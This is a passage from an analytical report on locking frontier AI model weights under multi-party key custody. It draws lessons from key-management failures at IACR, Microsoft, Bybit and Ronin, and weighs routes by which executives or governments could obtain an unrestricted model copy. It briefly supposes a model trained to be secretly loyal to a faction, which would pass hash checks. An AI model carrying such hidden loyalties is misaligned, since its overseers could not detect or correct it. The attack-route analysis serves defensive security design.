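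It is less clear whether Google withholds the key to Gemini's weights until a machine passes attestation. Buck, writing for NVIDIA, says that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted and hidden from the operator. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* goes further and says that model owners can protect their models from unauthorized access or tampering. Google Cloud quotes an NVIDIA executive who says only that the combination "enhances privacy and security". Google probably locks the Gemini weights it ships to customers, but these statements don't show how.

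This service is also hard to protect because the customer owns the building and can open the server. Google can't rely on a cloud company's guards to keep interposers out, so it would have to use contracts, sealed equipment or inspections to provide the physical protection that Intel and AMD leave to the operator.

OpenAI's 2024 proposal and Anthropic's 2025 design with Pattern Labs both describe ways to lock weights, but neither shows that the company has put them into practice. Buck reports that OpenAI runs ChatGPT and other services on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud, but he doesn't say whether the GPUs are in protected mode. The Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below SL3 is weak evidence against full adoption, since RAND calls for confidential computing only at SL4 and above.

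There is even less evidence for joint control. Neither NVIDIA's design, nor Corvex's announcement, nor Help Net Security's account of OPAQUE's standard describes a release that several independent parties must approve.

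## How does control of the keys fail?

There is no known case of model weights under joint custody, so the best evidence about how joint custody might fail comes from elections, email services and cryptocurrency exchanges, which have relied on similar keys for years.

### A custodian loses a share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its 2025 election on Helios, an online voting system. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held part of the key for decrypting the result. Decryption required all three, so that no two could work out the result or read individual votes on their own. In November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their private key. The other two had already submitted their parts of the decryption, but nobody could supply the third, so IACR voided the election and scheduled a new one.

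The IACR attributed the loss to "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". An expert made that mistake during a single election, and custodians of model weights would have to keep their key shares safe for years.

The consequences would also be worse, because IACR's members only had to vote again. A developer that had followed Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion to destroy the plaintext weights would have to retrain the model. Copies that were already running would last only until a crash or the end of their lease. A developer that worries about this may quietly keep a plaintext copy.

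IACR responded by adopting a two-of-three rule and a written procedure for trustees. Schneier (2025) reports the same change in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Commenters on his post object that any two trustees can now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One recommends a three-of-five rule, which still works if two shares are lost and prevents two trustees from colluding.

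Custodians can discover a lost share early by rehearsing the key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure. Before the developer destroys the plaintext, the custodians would use their shares to start the encrypted model on approved hardware. With a three-of-five rule, they can test every share in two sessions, one with custodians 1, 2 and 3 and another with custodians 3, 4 and 5. They could repeat this every few months. If one share is missing, the other four custodians can still create a complete new set.

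### A thief takes the key

In 2016, Microsoft created a key for signing login tokens, which identify users to a mail server. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used this key to forge tokens and read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China and concludes that the intrusion was preventable.

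Several of Microsoft's mistakes made the stolen key more useful:

- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023. The company replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No automatic alert told staff how old the key was.
- The key was only for consumer accounts. A flaw in the way Microsoft's software checked signatures meant that it also opened the mail of businesses and governments.
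- Microsoft didn't notice the forged passes. The State Department did, because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access.

By the time the board finished its review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft and still didn't know how or when it had happened. In September 2023, the company publicly named a crash file as the most probable source. It soon realized it had no evidence of a crash file containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The board considers a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because the victim can't tell whether the thief could do it again.

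A broker's wrapping key has similar power over the weights it protects, and a developer would find it harder to recover from the theft of one. After Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023, the intruders almost immediately went back to phishing for passwords. A thief who has already unwrapped a data key can still decrypt copied weights with it after the developer revokes the wrapping key.

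To guard against these mistakes, a broker should replace its keys automatically and alert every custodian when a replacement is overdue. Each wrapping key should protect only one model, and threshold decryption would leave no complete key on any machine. Each custodian should also get a live copy of the broker's log, so that they can spot an approval they never gave if a thief forges one with a stolen signing key. The log won't show anything that a thief decrypts offline.

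### Approvers sign something they can't read

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to Curvegrid (2025), a blockchain software company, every transaction from the wallet that held the money needed approval from three of six signers, and the transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet had three valid signatures.

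The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes a Safe{Wallet} statement that the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked the credentials for the company's Amazon cloud account. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Bybit's own investigators also traced the attack to a Safe developer's machine. The attackers then changed the web page, and an archived copy from 19 February already contains their script, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*.

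Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the script did:

1. It checked whether the person using the page was one of Bybit's signers. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. When a signer was about to approve a routine transfer, the script saved a copy of the transfer and replaced it with a different transaction.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's own signing device or software.
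4. After the signer approved it, the script put the original transfer back on the page and attached the signature for the replacement. The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer too.

The replacement overwrote the record of which program controlled the wallet, although it looked like a transfer of zero tokens. The new program belonged to the attackers, who emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or about three minutes.

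A careful signer might have noticed that the operation type field had changed from 0 to 1. But most of the transaction was a long string of digits and letters that nobody could read, and Bybit had used type 1 for a legitimate transaction the month before. Rivas and colleagues say the signers approved the transaction without carefully checking its contents, and that anyone designing such a system should expect signers to do this.

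Nobody had to steal a share or break the cryptography. Custodians of weights could be deceived in the same way, since the records they sign consist largely of hashes. If all the custodians use an approval page that the developer runs, an intruder could make the page show a small test model while they sign the hash of the most capable one. A dishonest developer could do the same.

To prevent this, each custodian needs an independent display, a separate device that reads the record they are about to sign and shows the model's name, the number of copies, the site and the expiry date in words. The device has to look up the model's name in a list of hashes that the custodian's own auditors have checked, because a name supplied by the developer could be false. The custodians should also buy their devices from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't deceive all of them.

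Rivas and colleagues suggest two further precautions for cryptocurrency wallets that also suit model weights. One is an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules before it goes through. For weights, the broker could automatically refuse software that isn't on the approved list, even if the custodians have signed for it. The other is to leave out powerful functions that the system doesn't need. Bybit's signers mostly moved money, but the same kind of signature could also authorize replacing the program that controlled the wallet.

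For the same reason, custodians should approve policy changes and model starts with different keys, so that an approval to start a model could never change who controls the broker. A three-day delay before policy changes take effect would also give a deceived custodian time to notice and object.

### Separate shares in the same hands

In 2022, thieves emptied the Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between two blockchains. NUS FinTech Lab's *Is the Bybit $1.5B Hack Crypto's Biggest Wake-Up Call* puts the loss at $620 million and links the theft to the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers whom investigators also blame for the Bybit theft.

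According to the usual account of the attack, a withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the machines that approved transactions. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. It also had temporary permission to use a fifth validator's signature during a busy period, and nobody withdrew that permission afterwards. A thief could therefore get all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis alone.

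Custody of weights could become concentrated in the same way. Suppose a regulator, a university and an auditing firm each hold a key share, and all three hire the same cloud security company because none of them wants to run a broker around the clock. The list of custodians still shows three institutions, but one administrator at that company can now use all three shares.

The custodians therefore need a record of everyone who can use each share, who may far outnumber its official holders. The record should include employers, cloud accounts, software suppliers, people with access to backups, and anyone covering for a colleague on leave. Under a three-of-five rule, no person or company should be able to use three shares, and ideally none should be able to use two. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, because people forget to cancel them.

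Bybit's signers had a weaker version of the same problem. They were different people with different keys, but they all relied on one web page.

### One secret on every machine

Some systems store the same secret in every machine's TEE. Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key TEE.fail reached, works this way. In the earlier WireTap research, breaking one machine on Secret's test network was enough to expose the shared secret.

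Sharing a secret this way makes a network more reliable, since any machine can take over from any other, but each extra machine is another place to steal the secret. If each machine has a 1% chance of being compromised, and these events are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 machines fails is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The version of dstack without Shamir shares has this weakness.

Inference servers can have the problem too, because all servers that load the same encrypted file share one data key. A developer could encrypt the file separately for each site, with its own key, so that a data key stolen at one site couldn't decrypt ciphertext from another. For ten sites, the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples would take up 20 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Separate keys don't help if the attacker can read the plaintext weights on the compromised server.

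### How many custodians are enough?

Suppose each of five custodians has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these events are independent. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure. Under a three-of-five rule, a thief succeeds if at least three custodians are compromised:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The first term covers the ten ways that exactly three of the five custodians can be compromised. The other two terms cover four and five compromised custodians. Under a five-of-five rule, the thief needs to compromise all five, which happens about once in 3.2 million years.

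Suppose each custodian also has a 5% chance of losing their share. Under a five-of-five rule, a single loss locks everyone out, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Under a three-of-five rule, at least three custodians have to lose their shares, so the chance of a lockout is again 0.12%.

These figures leave out events that affect everyone at once, such as a flaw in broker software that all the custodians use. The third column of this table adds a 1% chance of one event that compromises every custodian:

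| Rule | Theft, if custodians are independent | Theft, with a 1% shared event | Lockout, if custodians are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.00% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 23% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.00% | 0.003% |

With the shared event, a thief is almost ten times as likely to defeat the three-of-five rule. A five-of-nine rule would reduce the risk only from 1.11% to 1.00%, however carefully the four extra custodians guard their shares. Halving the chance of the shared event, for example by having the custodians use different broker software, would reduce the three-of-five risk to 0.62%. Once there are about five custodians, a developer gains much more from making them independent than from adding more.

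Ronin is an extreme case. If nine validators each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, a thief would get the five signatures needed 0.003% of the time. If one company can produce five signatures and has the same 5% chance of being compromised, the risk is at least 5%, or about 1,500 times as high.

The risk of theft also depends on how often custodians replace their shares. If they keep the same shares for ten years, a thief can collect them one by one. Each custodian then has a 40% chance of being compromised during the decade, and the risk of theft under a three-of-five rule rises to 32%. If they replace their shares every year, the thief has to compromise three custodians within one year, and the risk over the decade is about 1.2%. The same calculation applies to lost shares. A yearly ceremony in which custodians test and replace their shares therefore reduces both risks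 by more than 95%, provided that the custodians are independent.

### Outages and backups

A broker can also fail without anyone losing or stealing a key. Suppose each of five custodians runs a broker that works 99% of the time, and their failures are independent. A system that needs any three of the five brokers would be unavailable for about five minutes a year, while one that needs all five would be unavailable for about 18 days a year.

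A broker outage prevents new copies from starting and, if copies run on leases, can also stop those already running. Suppose a service uses 24-hour leases whose expirations are spread evenly through the day, and each copy requests renewal only at the last moment. A six-hour outage would stop a quarter of the copies. If each copy instead requests renewal after 12 hours and keeps trying, every copy has at least 12 hours left when an outage begins, so a six-hour outage stops none of them. Custodians can still stop a copy within a day by refusing to renew its lease.

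Outages are also dangerous because people may respond by weakening the controls on keys. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage, and a 2016 key stayed valid long enough for Storm-0558 to use it. After an outage at a key broker, engineers will face pressure to lengthen the leases, lower the threshold or keep a spare key for emergencies. Custodians should agree on an emergency procedure in advance, and it should require the same quorum as an ordinary start.

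Backing up key shares makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose each of the five custodians stores a second copy of their share in another place, with the same 5% risks of loss and theft. A custodian is locked out only if both copies are lost, which happens 0.25% of the time, but a thief needs only one copy, so the chance that a given share is stolen rises to 9.75%. Under a three-of-five rule, the lockout risk falls from 0.12% to almost zero, while the risk that a thief gets the key rises from 0.12% to 0.8%.

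Backups work better under a five-of-five rule. They cut the lockout risk from 23% to 1.2%, and a thief still has to steal a key or its backup from every custodian, which a thief manages about once in 100,000 years. The IACR trustees might have been better off keeping a spare copy of each key than lowering the threshold, because two trustees colluding would still not have had enough keys.

If the developer keeps a backup of the whole key in a safe with a 5% chance of theft, the total risk of theft is at least 5% under every rule in the table, because anyone who can open the safe doesn't need the custodians. Each custodian should therefore back up only their own share and store the backup where the others can't reach it. When the custodians replace their shares, they also have to destroy the old backups.

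### The chip makers' keys

Even custodians who protect their own keys perfectly depend on keys that belong to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. These companies sign the firmware their chips accept and the certificates a broker uses to check whether an attestation is genuine. Someone with a firmware signing key could sign an update that copies a guest's memory. An attacker who had the key that certifies chips could certify a fake chip and forge attestations for any software. No quorum of custodians controls these keys, and a government might be able to order a manufacturer to use them.

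The key that TEE.fail extracted covers only one Intel server, whereas a stolen manufacturer's key could cover every chip of a given type.

Attackers have also stolen keys from a security supplier to get at its customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes a 2011 intrusion at RSA, which industry links to Storm-0558. The intruders stole secret keys for SecurID devices, which generate login codes and had tens of millions of users at the time. Customers could not have prevented the theft, however carefully they looked after their own devices.

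A manufacturer's key is an especially serious shared risk. Even if five institutions run different brokers in five countries, all the brokers check the same attestation from the same machine, so they will all accept a good forgery. A 1% yearly chance that someone steals the manufacturer's key would therefore have the same effect as the shared event in the table.

A release policy can reduce this dependence. The broker can accept only firmware whose hash auditors have approved, instead of anything the manufacturer has signed. A thief with the firmware signing key could still load malicious firmware, but the chip would report a different hash, as long as the part that measures the firmware is not compromised. The custodians can also record each approved chip's public key when they inspect the machine. A made-up chip identity would then fail the check even with a valid certificate. This works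 well for an NVIDIA GPU, whose identity key never changes, but Intel's attestation keys change with security updates, so the custodians would have to approve a new list after each update.

Using separate suppliers helps protect the custodians' brokers. If one broker runs on Intel hardware, another on AMD and a third on a hardware security module from another company, a key stolen from one manufacturer won't expose all three shares. The machine that runs the model is harder to diversify because its confidential virtual machine depends on one processor maker. Custodians can require valid reports from both the processor and the GPU, but TEE.fail showed that an attacker can use a genuine GPU report from another computer. They could also ask a representative at the site to confirm, over a separate channel, that the key request comes from an inspected machine. This slows every startup, but a thief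 can't forge the confirmation with a manufacturer's signing key.

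## Would the scheme stop officials or executives who control the machines?

A president or chief executive who wants a private copy of a model may not have to steal a key, because some of the custodians may work for them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) why such a copy could be dangerous. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell outsiders about it. AI systems that replaced these people would remove that check, so a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy. This would take far more capable AI than existed when the paper was published in April 2025.

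Withholding a decryption key is most useful if the danger comes from exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have a model that can design weapons or hack military systems and nobody else does. It's much less useful if somebody has trained the model to be secretly loyal to them. The custodians would see that the file's hash matched the approved one and start the model without knowing about its loyalty.

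Forethought recommends security that holds even against a developer's most senior executives. It is especially concerned about models without trained refusals, which employees can often use internally. Developers could require several parties' permission to use these models, or allow access only through interfaces that log and monitor use. Both measures also need strong weight security. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but still expect them to help, partly because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. If that's right, a scheme that only delays such a group would still be useful.

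### Five routes to an unrestricted copy

Suppose a developer has encrypted its most capable model and kept no plaintext. Any three of five custodians can release the key. The approved software contains the authorization check described earlier, and every copy runs on a 24-hour lease. A small group that includes the chief executive or the head of government wants a copy without the check. The delays in this table are rough estimates:

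| Route | Who must cooperate | Record left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the storage | One storage administrator | Access logs, which the group may be able to delete | Under an hour to copy, but the copy is inert |
| Order the custodians to approve | Three custodians | Signed approvals in each custodian's log | Minutes to a day |
| Get new software approved | The developer's engineers and three custodians | The new measurement and the source code | Days or weeks, or no extra time inside a routine update |
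| Seize the data center | Soldiers or police, and hardware specialists | The seizure itself | Hours if the specialists are ready, otherwise indefinite |
| Arrange a second deployment | The developer's management and a government customer | A contract, possibly secret | Weeks to months |

The scheme works best against an order to copy the storage. Copying two terabytes takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but the copy is encrypted, and no order can make an administrator hand over a key they don't have. This protection depends heavily on there being no unencrypted copy of the weights. An executive could still ask the research team for a retrained version. Forethought notes that technical staff fine-tune models all the time, and that any fine-tuning process could produce a model that ignores its original rules.

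If the custodians answer to the group, it can quickly get their approval by ordering them to give it. Government agencies obeyed a similar order quickly after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 27 February 2026, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists about a dozen agencies that took steps to comply, some of them that same day. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff to remove it, although Congress set up both as independent commissions. This is only indirect evidence, because officials may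 find it easier to stop using a product than to start a dangerous model. But it suggests that a dozen agencies acting as custodians would be equivalent to far fewer than a dozen independent ones.

The group could instead ask the custodians to approve new software that skips the authorization check for one account. If the software also saves the plaintext weights to disk, the group needs to start it only once to get a usable copy. Weekly software updates would give the group 52 chances a year to get such a change past the auditors. Forethought suggests dividing the development work between teams and having several people review all the code, but concedes that two people could conspire.

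A public transparency log would help. It is a record of software releases that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. Gloria Z discusses such logs as a way to stop a company from giving one user a doctored version. If the brokers refused any software that wasn't in the log, outsiders would at least know that a new version existed. Even a classified project could publish a hash of its software.

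Soldiers who seize the data center, or a chief executive whose company already owns it, have the encrypted files and the copies that are already running. Those copies run until staff cut the power or the custodians let the leases expire. Until then, the data key is in the servers' memory, and whoever controls the building can try to extract it with the hardware attacks described earlier. Once the leases have expired, there should be no key left in the building, so they again need three custodians. They may try to seize the custodians or their shares too, which is a good reason to keep some shares in other countries.

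A government's easiest way around the scheme is probably to set up a second, lawful deployment with its own key and release policy, over which the custodians of the first have no say. The Pentagon already uses separate models. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a platform from the defense software company Palantir, for data classified up to "secret". The Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. The court order describes a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It also describes monitoring that records risk scores but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic knew about these arrangements, and they were legal.

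To close this route, the quorum has to control every new copy of the model, including versions adapted for one customer. Even then, the customer can go to another developer. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Because a rule that binds one company may just send customers elsewhere, it would have to cover every developer with a comparable model. Enforcing it would also take more than inspecting the official deployment. Gloria Z points out that a server can run an unmonitored virtual machine alongside an approved one, and inspectors can learn nothing about the unmonitored one from the approved one's attestation.

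### Choosing custodians whom one person can't command

A quorum of custodians has a real veto only if no single person controls enough shares to reach the threshold. A person's total includes the shares they could command and those they could reassign by dismissing the holder. If anyone's total reaches the threshold, the quorum provides only delay and a record.

| Custodians | Can one person command or dismiss a quorum? | Main weakness |
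|---|---|---|
| Developer and ministry, both required | Possibly, if the government can legally compel the developer | Two allies are enough |
| Several agencies under one executive | Yes, the head of the executive | The number of agencies hardly matters |
| Executive, legislature and court, all required | No, as long as legislators and judges are secure in their posts | Any one of them can block a start |
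| Allied states | No | A foreign government may be able to block a start |

A developer and a ministry are a poor pair to hold the shares. Forethought expects the greatest danger to come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and these people would either hold the shares or be the bosses of those who did.

Choosing custodians from different institutions doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the five custodians are the developer, the defense ministry, an AI regulator, a legislative committee and a court. The head of government commands the ministry, can dismiss the regulator's director, and may be able to compel the developer by law. One person could therefore control three of the five custodians, which is enough to meet a threshold of three.

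A safer scheme would divide the key into three parts, one for each branch of government, and require all three. Each branch would split its part among three people, any two of whom could supply it. A president who commands every custodian in the executive branch would still have only one part. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, as in the earlier example, and losses are independent, the risk of a lockout is about 2.2%, close to the 2.3% for a four-of-five rule.

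If a key share belongs to an office, a leader can keep dismissing the people who hold that office until someone agrees to use the share. President Nixon overcame similar refusals in October 1973, when he told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. To guard against this, a new custodian should receive a share only after the other custodians consent and a waiting period has passed.

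A court that holds a share of the key is much more useful than one that reviews decisions afterwards. In the Anthropic case, a judge first suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, and the final ruling came on 27 August. A group could do a lot with an unrestricted model in 27 days. If a court has to approve each start, the model stays off while the judges deliberate.

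Allied states have shared control of a powerful technology before. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint committee of the United States, Britain and Canada for work on the atomic bomb. In the agreement, the United States and Britain also promised not to use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up its veto in 1948. But American forces held the bombs, so Britain could not have physically prevented their use. An ally with a key share would not have to rely on a promise alone.

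### What the law allows

The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts the government considers necessary for national defense and fill them before other orders. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk instead of using the Act, so the court didn't have to decide how far the Act reaches.

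Under the custody scheme, an order against the developer might demand the encrypted file, the developer's key share, and software without the authorization check. The file would be useless by itself, and the key share would give the government only one share out of five. The software would be more valuable, but the developer has a constitutional argument against having to write it. The digital rights group EFF contends that forcing a company to rewrite its code to remove guardrails compels it to express something different, which the US Constitution forbids. EFF was arguing in support of Anthropic, and a court might see a military emergency differently. Even if the developer lost, the custodians would still have to approve the new software.

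The cryptography helps because an order to one company would not be enough. The government would have to compel three custodians, some of whom may be judges or foreigners. But it could also order the developer to train another model and keep its weights unencrypted. That would take months and a great deal of computing power, but it wouldn't involve the custodians.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendors, so a developer that refuses can still lose its customer. Winning one case may not end the dispute. Anthropic (2026) explains in an appeal brief that the Pentagon had also designated the company a risk under a different statute. In April, an appeals court declined to pause that designation, according to Bloomberg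 Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After the California ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. Custodians who resist an order may therefore have to defend themselves in several courts at once.

A legislature could write the quorum into law. The statute could forbid running the model without the custodians' approval, apply the same rule to every later deployment, and protect custodians from dismissal. Forethought notes that laws, though hard to establish, are also hard to remove. A leader with a loyal majority could repeal this one, but the repeal would be public, and until it passed, officials would have a legal reason to refuse to bypass the custodians.

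### Networks with no outside connection

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive systems on networks cut off from the internet. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company also can't see the prompts, so its limits on use are only contract terms.

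Custodians can have a veto on such a network only if the operator installs a key broker inside it. The broker needs a clock and lists of revoked chips and withdrawn software. The operator controls everything that reaches the broker, so it can withhold a new list and keep using software with a known flaw. It can also prevent the custodians from seeing the broker's log.

Custodians can make this harder by numbering and signing every list and by having the approved software stop if no newer list arrives. A data diode, the one-way link in RAND's secure data center, could bring the lists in without letting secrets out. But the custodians would get no confirmation that a list had arrived, and a broken link could shut down a military system.

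The software also can't get the time from an outside source. Counting output, as suggested earlier for leases, is a poor substitute for a clock. Suppose a server can produce 5,000 tokens per second, or about 13 billion in 30 days, and a courier brings an approval for that many. At full capacity, the server would use up the approval in a month. A small group that ran it at 1% capacity could make the same approval last more than eight years.

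A better option is for the custodians to install their own tamper-resistant broker in the building, with its own battery-powered clock, and send inspectors to check it. The inspectors would need security clearances, which the executive usually grants and can withdraw. A head of government could keep them out without formally dismissing any custodian, so joint control on a disconnected network depends mostly on who may enter the building.

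### Foreign vetoes and emergency access

Governments have a strong objection to the scheme, because a company or a foreign state could switch off their systems in a crisis. Under secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, warned in a memo that the company might disable its model, Claude, or change how it behaves during military operations. Defense One (2026) quotes him imagining that the model "stops working" during a mission. Its sources thought replacing Claude could take twelve months or longer, though a Pentagon official expected other models to be widely available before the summer.

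The memo was wrong about Anthropic, which had no way to do this. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing in which the company said it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed. But custody with leases would create one, so Michael's objection is stronger against this scheme than it was against Anthropic.

Custodians can address much of this problem by setting different thresholds for starting copies and renewing them. Suppose the state holds two of the five shares, a new copy needs three approvals, and a renewal needs two. The state can then keep its approved copies running, whatever the company or its allies do, but it can't start more copies or change the software on its own. This also means that nobody else can stop those copies if the state misuses them, so the custodians have to put strict limits in the original approval, such as a maximum number of copies and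 a final expiry date.

The state may need more copies in an emergency, when some custodians are asleep, unreachable or dead. Michael objected to a suggestion that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its rules, and a quorum would require several such calls. Giving the head of government an emergency key would solve this, but it would also let a coup leader who held the key act without the custodians' approval. Forethought warns that a war or disaster can lead to rushed deployments with little scrutiny, and a group planning a coup might declare an emergency for that reason.

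A safer method is for the ordinary quorum to approve a reserve in peacetime, for example 20 extra copies for 72 hours, running software that still contains the authorization check. The state could start them without further approval, and the brokers would alert every custodian and the legislature. A second use would need a new approval. Each custodian should name deputies in advance, so that the full quorum is still available if people die. On a disconnected network, the operator could suppress the alerts, so the limits in the software would matter more.

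### Power for the custodians

The scheme also gives custodians power. Under a five-of-five rule, any custodian could demand favors in return for a signature. Under a three-of-five rule, three custodians could approve a copy for their own purposes if an operator helped. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would also apply to unelected custodians.

The usual argument for custodians is that someone always has this power, and without a quorum it may be a single chief executive or president. That is a good reason for having custodians, but not for giving them wide discretion. They should decide only matters covered by the release policy, publish their reasons where secrecy allows, and serve fixed terms. A court could hear complaints about refusals.

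Locking the weights could also create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. If the custodians approve a copy for the president's staff but refuse one to the legislature, they help concentrate power. Forethought wants developers to share strategic capabilities widely, and to give trusted outsiders, such as auditors and representatives of several parties, access to more dangerous ones. Custodians could follow this approach by approving monitored copies for the bodies that oversee the executive whenever they approve one for the executive.

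### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for US weapons in Europe (National Security Action Memorandum 160). Allied forces operated some of the aircraft and missiles that carried the weapons, so people without the authority to use a weapon might have physical control of it. A developer whose weights are on someone else's servers has a similar problem.

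The code locks on US nuclear weapons guard against thieves, allies and disobedient officers. They don't restrain the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. The locks show that a code can separate possession of a weapon from the authority to use it, but they aren't a precedent for dividing that authority between institutions.

People who fear being locked out of a system may also weaken its security. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force had set an unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies it.

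Securing a weapon with a lock is much easier than securing a model with encryption, because a weapon can't be duplicated. Someone who defeats the lock on a stolen bomb has one bomb, and its owner will probably notice that it's gone, but a model that has been decrypted once can be copied thousands of times while the original stays where it was.
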